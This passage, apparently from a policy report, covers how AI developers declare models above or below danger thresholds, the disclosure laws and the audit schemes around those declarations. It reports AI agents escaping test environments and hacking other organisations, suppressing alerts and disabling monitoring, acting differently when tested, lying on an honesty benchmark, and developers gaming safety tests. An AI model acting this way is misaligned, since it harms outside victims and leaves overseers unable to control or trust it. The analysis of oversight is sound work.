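Of the three claims, the best supported is that companies over-claim. Six companies promised to publish a safety framework but hadn't done so ten months after the deadline. The White House scores are weaker evidence because they measure only what companies disclosed. None of this evidence shows that carelessness is the cause.

There is hardly any evidence that scrupulous AI developers hold back from pledges. Companies with existing frameworks signed the Seoul commitments, and the leading developers were among the first to sign the White House commitments. The best-known refusal came from a company that disliked the rules. One reason may be that a scrupulous developer that would hesitate to declare "this system is safe" can sign a vague promise to manage risks without much doubt. Pledges are therefore a poor test of whether scrupulous developers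 under-claim, which is more likely to happen in statements about what a particular model can do.

In the few comparisons available, signatories also look slightly better than non-signatories, though the samples are tiny. A pledge that nearly every leading developer signs is more likely to be uninformative than to mark the worse developers. For example, Anthropic and Cohere both signed the White House commitments, promised a framework at Seoul and signed the EU's code, so these pledges don't help someone choose between them.

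## What AI developers say about dangerous models, and what candour costs them

An AI developer's safety framework sets a danger threshold for abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon. Under most frameworks, only models above the threshold need stricter safeguards. The developer tests each new model against this threshold and declares it above or below, usually in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its risks and tests.

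"Below the threshold" is a self-declared yes-or-no label, which a developer can over-claim or under-claim. Frameworks with several levels have the same problem at every boundary. For example, a model that OpenAI rates "High" for cybersecurity is above one threshold and below the next, "Critical".

### Why "below" is harder to prove than "above"

A single test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability shows only that the testers' methods didn't bring it out. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares the release documents for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and highlights a caveat in OpenAI's card for o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. It had also tested a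 near-final version, so the released model could behave somewhat differently.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. If it does, each new testing method has a 5 percent chance of revealing that ability, independently of the others.

| Ways of testing | Chance of finding the ability if the model has it | Chance that the model has it if the tests found nothing |
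|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 44% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 4% |

If the model has the ability, a developer that tries only five methods will usually miss it and can sincerely declare the model below the threshold, while one that tries 60 will almost certainly find it and have to declare the model above it. If neither finds anything, both can publish the same statement, although the remaining risk is about ten times as high for the developer that tried five.

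Thorough testing eventually justifies the word "below" in this example. But real testing methods overlap, so the sixtieth may add little to the first ten, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

### What developers have declared

The table compares declarations by five developers. Samadi describes those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the OpenAI case, and Gallagher covers the xAI case. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project and so has an interest in finding broken promises.

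| Developer and model | Declaration | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Could not rule out that the model was above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 124-page system card, including outside tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Did not reach any "Critical Capability Level" | Short model card, separate safety report and notes on methods |
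| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, acceptable after them | One long report with scores and confidence intervals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | "High" for cybersecurity, but no long-range autonomy | Indirect tests of autonomy and internal experts' judgement |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | The framework's limit on lying did not apply to a coding model | A test score well over the limit |

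Anthropic's framework let testers confirm an ability, rule it out, or report that they could do neither. They could do neither with Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards that its policy requires for models above the threshold. If the model was in fact below the threshold, Anthropic claimed less safety than it could have and applied safeguards the model didn't need. But it told readers what it doubted and why, which it wouldn't have done by leaving a safety label blank.

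Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested different models against thresholds each company had written itself, so their statements don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was the safer model, though a reader comparing them might conclude that it was. Google DeepMind explained its thresholds and reasoning in the separate safety report, but someone who read only the short model card would have seen something close to a yes-or-no label.

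Meta made two statements about Muse Spark, one about the model and one about the product. Samadi considers this unusually valuable, because people often confuse what a model can do with the risk from the version on sale. The statement about the product depends on how well the safeguards work, so readers need evidence about the safeguards as well as the model. The statement about the model matters more if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without many of the product's safeguards.

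Unlike Anthropic, which added safeguards because it couldn't rule out an ability, OpenAI left safeguards off because it hadn't found one. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said these were needed only if the risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", but OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Developers can choose either approach if their frameworks don't specify what happens after inconclusive tests.

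OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that its tests supported the rating. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A successful break-in is direct evidence of the ability, so an outsider could back up this rating more easily than Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's thresholds, which no single result could confirm.

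Developers may admit a danger for commercial reasons as well as ethical ones, though. A high cybersecurity risk rating also shows customers how capable a model is, and some want that ability. The incentive is weaker for biological weapons, since few legitimate customers would buy a model for its ability to help make them.

### Thin evidence, and none

xAI published an unusually precise rule in August 2025. It would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

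A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. One such score may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect when there is a pass mark.

Google promises in its framework to run new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk tests, a spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further tests and that these confirmed the model "was safe to launch".

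That may well have been true, but without published results it was little more than a yes-or-no claim. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google had cited tests of the wrong model.

Some developers make no declaration. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework in 2025, so they had no public threshold to compare a model with. Their silence is weak evidence about their models. A company without a framework may have tested thoroughly in private or hardly at all, and it would not have broken a promise in either case.

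### Disclosure and the EU's planned investigations

Developers will learn to admit less if they see the most candid companies suffer the most. Events in 2026 gave them some reason to think candour would hurt them, but the authorities may have been responding to what the companies did rather than to their candour.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that in the summer of 2026 their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The European Commission sent both companies questions in October and is preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open them in December or wait until January. If it finds that a company broke the AI Act's rules on transparency or reducing risk, it can fine that company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

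The Commission is preparing to investigate the two companies that disclosed accidents. The argument that this punishes candour depends on whether other developers have had similar accidents and kept quiet. An OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

But hacking another organisation is a good reason for an investigation, however the hack is discovered. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping its incident secret, because by its own account it learned of the attack from the victim, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure would be a better test of candour if the company announced attacks that nobody else had noticed.

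Comparing these companies with a developer that kept quiet about a similar accident until someone else made it public would help separate the two explanations. If the Commission treated that developer just as severely, the conduct would be the more likely cause. If it treated that developer much more gently, the difference would be hard to explain without some penalty for candour.

The law is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers accidents during internal testing, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption does apply, the companies will have faced months of official questions about conduct that broke no rule in the Act. Disclosure would then have harmed them even without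 a fine, and a company with an unreported accident might decide to keep it quiet.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

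Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI says the suit singles it out and that it has been transparent, including by publishing technical and independent reports. A lawyer at another AI company who read the complaint might well advise publishing less.

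Much of the suit, however, accuses OpenAI of too little candour. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

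If these allegations are true, OpenAI got into trouble partly for assuring the public of strict controls that it didn't have. Some of the evidence came from its disclosures, and some from its silence about the other incidents. But the figure of 80 was itself a disclosure, which OpenAI made to investigators who then published it, and other firms will notice that too when they decide how to answer the next subpoena.

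Bonta has also pursued a company over problems it hadn't disclosed itself. His office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexually explicit images of people that its chatbot, Grok, had made without their consent, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. This somewhat supports the view that officials respond to conduct, though the harm was very different and a letter is milder than a lawsuit.

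The possible penalties are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its unfair-competition law, and the court may count violations in several ways. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost far more.

### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explaining that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a system had those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued.

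Here the cost of candour came from the company's own rule. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its model is above the threshold, and a one-in-ten chance that anyone would discover a false "below". If declaring "above" costs 10, the developer gains by declaring "below" unless discovery would cost it more than

10 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 200

If a developer loses only 1 by declaring "above", the figure falls to 20. Milder consequences can therefore make declarations more honest, but they also make them less useful for safety, because "above" no longer means that the developer will stop.

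Competition may explain the revision better than any difficulty with honesty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A promise to pause would have been hard to keep even if every test result had been clear. The two explanations are compatible, since companies are under more pressure to say "below" when competitors won't wait.

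Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. The decision on Claude Opus 4 gives his view some support, because the company accepted stricter safeguards without firm evidence that the model needed them. But those safeguards burdened the company much less than a pause would have, so the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have declared if it had faced a pause instead.

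### What two state laws require

California and New York have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main duties in both laws apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

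| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
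| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk, and may use several tiers.

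The ban on false statements in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that called a model safe without testing it might believe the claim, but a court could still find it unreasonable. The law can therefore cover careless overclaiming as well as lies, whereas the Energy Star warning covered only intentional falsehoods.

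The laws also limit how much developers can withhold. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of any outside testing. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions as far as it can.

Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed over whether the ban would make companies quieter. One argued that it gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, especially in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require them to say anything. Another, tlevin, replied that the penalty does more good than harm if the law also forces companies to disclose enough detail. Both may be right, since official reports could become more accurate while staff become more guarded elsewhere.

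### An alleged breach, and the reward for vagueness

GPT-5.3-Codex may become the first test of SB 53. The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and so the law, by releasing the model without the special safeguards. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". On a later page, Gallagher notes, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

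OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law, but called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Gallagher, writing some weeks later, mentions no penalty for OpenAI over this model, or for Google or xAI over theirs.

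Whichever reading is right, both laws give large developers a reason to be vague, because they fine those that fail to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises not to release a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time could face a fine for releasing one that lies 51 percent of the time, while a company that promises only to "take honesty into account" could release almost any model without breaking its promise. Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its limit only because xAI had published the limit as a number.

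Anthropic's response to SB 53 is consistent with this incentive. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed scaling policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic may have wanted to retain its more ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it revised one, and a company limited to one document might have made it vague. But the state can enforce only the weaker compliance framework.

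New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may make the least detailed frameworks harder to defend. The state can also add reporting requirements through regulations. Neither provision guarantees that companies will make strict promises, since they can describe a weak procedure at length.

California's fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual sales of $20 billion would be $600 million. California's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and its ban on false statements had no exception for good faith. There is an argument for keeping the exception, because it protects honest developers who are unsure, but the smaller fine also protects developers that didn't check.

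### Confidential reports

Incident reports could make candour less risky for developers. California and New York exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Their incident-reporting rules penalise a developer for failing to report an accident, but not for having one.

However, the reports will miss many accidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California has a similar category. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escaped from a test but hurt nobody. Some of the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to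 investigators may have been like this.

Reporting carries some risk too. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal or state agencies. New York's regulators must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who can sue the developer for breaking its own framework. Both laws tie penalties to the severity of the violation. EPA's policy provides for reduced penalties when polluters report their own violations, but neither law mentions a similar reduction.

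## Disclosure designs for AI developers compared

A form could let AI developers choose between two statements about a system, "meets the standard, evidence attached" and "probably meets it, tests incomplete", instead of ticking a box. A developer could also choose neither. The public would learn more from the answers if someone checked the evidence.

This example uses the same two hundred developers and invented rates as before. If nobody checks, the results match those for the earlier middle grade, because careless developers still make the top claim for 90 systems and attach whatever files they have. Now suppose an examiner reads the evidence behind every top claim and rejects the claim if the evidence is too weak. Suppose also that the careless developers have good enough evidence for only 13 of their 90 systems, 10 of which meet the standard, and make the middle claim for the other 77.

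| Statement | Systems, if nobody checks | Share that meet the standard | Systems, if someone checks | Share that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard, evidence attached | 131 | 58% | 54 | 93% |
| Probably meets it, tests incomplete | 50 | 80% | 127 | 52% |
| Neither | 19 | 21% | 19 | 21% |

If no one checks the claims, buyers can use the modest middle claim to identify safer developers only until careless developers start making it too. If careless developers switched 33 of their 90 systems to the middle claim, about 64 percent of the systems behind each claim would meet the standard, and buyers could no longer use the claims to tell which systems were more likely to meet it.

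Grades let scrupulous developers make a true claim, and checks put the claims in the right order. Scrupulous developers with incomplete tests do lose something when checks are added, because they then share the middle claim with 77 careless systems. That gives them a reason to finish testing.

### Comply or explain

Developers could respond to a code of practice point by point, stating either that they comply or why they don't. Companies listed in Britain have reported against a code for their boards this way since the 1990s. For example, a company may let one person serve as both chair and chief executive, as long as it explains the choice to shareholders.

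Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud followed 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010). Compliance with the governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave a stock explanation that was little use to shareholders. In a related study, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with good reasons for departing from the code performed better than those that complied with all of it.

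Those companies resemble the scrupulous developer that leaves the box empty, because a yes-or-no label for full compliance would have made them look worse than they were. The parallel is loose, since business performance isn't safety and the researchers had to decide which reasons were good.

An AI developer with doubts could write "not yet met: five successful attacks in 500 attempts, two of them unexplained", which would take only some staff time. But the method puts the burden on the wrong companies, because only developers that admit a gap have to write an explanation. A careless developer can save itself work by answering "comply" to everything.

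Under South Africa's King IV code, companies explain how they apply every principle. An AI code could likewise have developers give the test result behind each "comply". It should also let them answer "don't know", so that they don't have to guess.

### Safety cases and published risk reports

Brundage and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The structure lets a reader see which steps the conclusion depends on.

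Suppose a developer argues that criminals can't use its model to plan cyberattacks, because a filter blocks dangerous requests and a monitoring team catches anyone who gets past the filter. In tests, the filter misses one attack in 20 and the team misses one in 10. If the two failures are independent, one attack in 200 gets past both. But if the attacks that fool the filter are also the ones the team finds hardest to spot, as many as one in 20 could get past both. A reader of the safety case could see that the developer had assumed independence and ask it to test the two safeguards together.

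A developer can also say which step in its argument it doubts, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A safety case or detailed risk report therefore gives scrupulous developers a lot of room to be honest.

Over-claiming is harder to prevent, because the developer writes the document, chooses the evidence, and can publish something too vague to be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75 percent had some safety content. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", which is true of almost any language model, and did not describe a test or its result.

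Most of these models are less advanced than those safety frameworks cover, so leading developers' reports may well be better. Chae and colleagues also found almost no link between a model's downloads and the number of safety terms in its documentation. Counting terms is a crude measure, but the result suggests users aren't rewarding developers who write more about safety.

Disclosing more can hurt a developer. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a developer that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weaknesses, while a competitor that publishes little avoids the problem. They advocate independent certification, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks of disclosure. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the company's own research, shows that the risk is real.

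Many readers, including some investors, also can't judge a long technical argument and need someone to read the reports for them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. In it, 73 percent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

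### Outside scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). The table shows the overall results and the results for two of the six areas.

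| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
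| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

A scorecard doesn't depend on companies claiming anything, so it can distinguish between companies that look identical on a list of signatories. Anthropic and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but Anthropic came first on the scorecard and Mistral came last.

The Index also provides no evidence that the companies that stayed out of the pledges are better than those that signed. Two of the companies that stayed out, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored badly. But the experts relied mainly on public information, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work.

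The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the Index. They may be better developers, but the survey also gave them a chance to supply evidence, and answering it was one of the indicators. Signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code also counted, so the Index is a poor independent test of whether signatories are safer. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe, which a company could disagree with even if it ran excellent tests.

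Over-claiming is a more serious weakness. The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. A developer could therefore gain marks by exaggerating its testing in a system card.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, measures only how much developers disclose about their main models, on a 100-point scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That drop somewhat exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31.

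According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, which scored around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest. IBM is also one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a full safety framework, so a buyer would be wrong to read its score as a safety rating.

Scorecards can get companies to publish information they otherwise wouldn't. For the 2024 edition of Stanford CRFM's transparency index, developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team wrote the other six, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic was among the six, so declining to write a report isn't a reliable sign of a careless developer.

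Some scorecards test the models themselves instead of relying on the company's word. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a new tracker of how leading models behave as agents found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst. Outsiders can test only models they can access, so these tests can't cover a company's internal models.

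### How developers could game a score

A company can raise its score on a known test without making its product any safer. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how, using a mathematical model of a video or social media platform. An auditor runs the platform's recommendations through a detector that scores each item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and passes the platform if the average is low enough. But two posts with the same meaning can get different scores because of their wording, so the platform can lower its average by showing the one that scores lower.

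In their example, the platform passes if its average score is at most 0.20. Every kind of harmful content has at least one version that scores 0.85 or more, but one harmful item has a reworded version that scores only 0.10. A platform could recommend only that version and pass, although everything it showed was harmful.

Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of an item the highest score that any version gets. Each harmful item then counts for at least 0.85, so a platform with an average of 0.20 can have at most

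0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5 percent

harmful recommendations. The auditor can guarantee that limit whatever the platform does, as long as the auditor has correctly identified which items mean the same thing. The researchers tested this only on artificial data.

AI developers could pass a public safety test by training a model to refuse the exact questions in it. An examiner could counter this by asking each dangerous question in many ways and scoring the model on its worst answer, but would still miss any wording they hadn't thought of.

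### Audits in four levels

An auditor with access to a company's internal records can check claims that a scorecard's graders have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thoroughly the auditor has investigated.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One system, in several versions and settings, and a little internal information | Yes, the best of current practice |
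| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems in more depth, full safety cases and other internal documents, staff interviews | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The models' internal workings, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect active deception, including how the company uses its computing hardware | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the cutting edge. Audits at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to expose deliberate fraud. This matters less if most over-claiming comes from carelessness, because a developer that never ran the tests will struggle to produce the results even for a short audit.

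The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which might be that a company's safeguards are terrible. Because a buyer could easily misread the levels as safety ratings, an audit result needs to state both what the auditor concluded and how sure the auditor is.

A correct audit can also mislead people. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that controls its main product well but uses a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company. A company might also relax a filter or give its model a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state what each conclusion assumes, and that the conclusion should lapse once an assumption stops being true.

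Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Expiry dates would help with out-of-date findings but wouldn't give auditors better tests.

### Who pays the auditor and who sees the evidence

Auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient, as it gave TRUSTe.

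There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

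The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rules alone. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure a second time than a company's ability to control its AI agents. Still, a regulator could copy the whole arrangement by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself.

Brundage and colleagues favour exploring other ways to pay auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

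Auditors may also need to see confidential evidence, such as security arrangements that would help a thief or test questions that would help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board and in some cases regulators could read the full report, while the public would get a shortened version.

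Outsiders then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. They may also see few bad results, because developers can fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety but makes it harder to tell which developers were careful from the start.

### What governments require so far

Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them.

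Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own stated procedures, so they will catch a company that promises a test and never runs it. A list of signatories or a scorecard can't reliably reveal that. But a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass, much as chemical plants could pass Responsible Care's audits without cutting their emissions.

The law also sets rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. These rules could matter as much as the audits, because if the public learns only that a company has been audited, that won't distinguish it from any other large developer.

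Connecticut has taken the more cautious step of piloting independent verifiers. The pilot would be most informative if the verifiers' findings could be compared with developers' earlier claims, so that over-claims could be counted directly.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. "We have hired an auditor" is also a yes-or-no claim, and a company could truthfully make it before the auditor had examined anything.

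Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for fees, but the government would have to recruit enough people with the right skills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

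### Random audits with penalties

If there are too many claims to audit, a regulator can check a random sample and punish the false ones. Suppose it audits 20 of the 131 top claims in the example where nobody had been checking. Each developer then faces about a 15 percent chance of an audit. If a false claim is worth $10 million to a developer, and an audit always exposes one, the penalty has to exceed

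$10 million × 131/20 = $65.5 million

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California, audits at this rate would deter only false claims worth less than about $150,000. If audits exposed only half of the false claims they examined, the penalty needed to deter the $10 million claim would double to $131 million.

Penalties this large would also deter scrupulous developers from making the top claim. A regulator could reduce that problem by penalizing missing or fabricated evidence, but not failures that honest tests missed. The middle claim would also give these developers a safer option.

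Random audits could also show whether a label is perverse, if they included some systems whose developers made no claim. If 93 percent of systems in one group met the standard and 52 percent in the other did, about 20 audits of each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 58 and 64 percent, the regulator would need about 1,000 audits of each group, and there aren't that many advanced AI developers in the world.

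It makes sense to audit all of the largest developers, as Illinois plans to do, because there are so few of them. Random audits are better suited to the much larger number of companies that build products on other companies' models, such as providers that declare their systems exempt from the EU's high-risk rules.

### Protection for honest doubt

None of these designs will encourage developers to admit doubts if doing so harms them more than staying silent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a risk a company has documented but not fixed can harm the company more than one it never acknowledged.

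A law could protect a developer that reports a doubt promptly, attaches its evidence and says what it will do. Prosecutors could still act on any harm the system caused, but they couldn't treat the report as proof of wrongdoing. The EPA, for example, reduces penalties for polluters that report their own violations.

Employees may also know about doubts their company would rather not publish. The Illinois law sets up confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This also helps with over-claiming, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows a test never took place.

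Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which legally protect outside examiners who do safety research or audits in good faith. They would offer these only to auditors who follow established good practice, so that the protection doesn't excuse bad work.

Careless developers could abuse a shield by reporting vague doubts about everything, much as some app developers declared every kind of data as a precaution. The shield should therefore cover only specific doubts with evidence attached. It should also expire, or a developer could report a danger once and then do nothing about it.

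### Small developers

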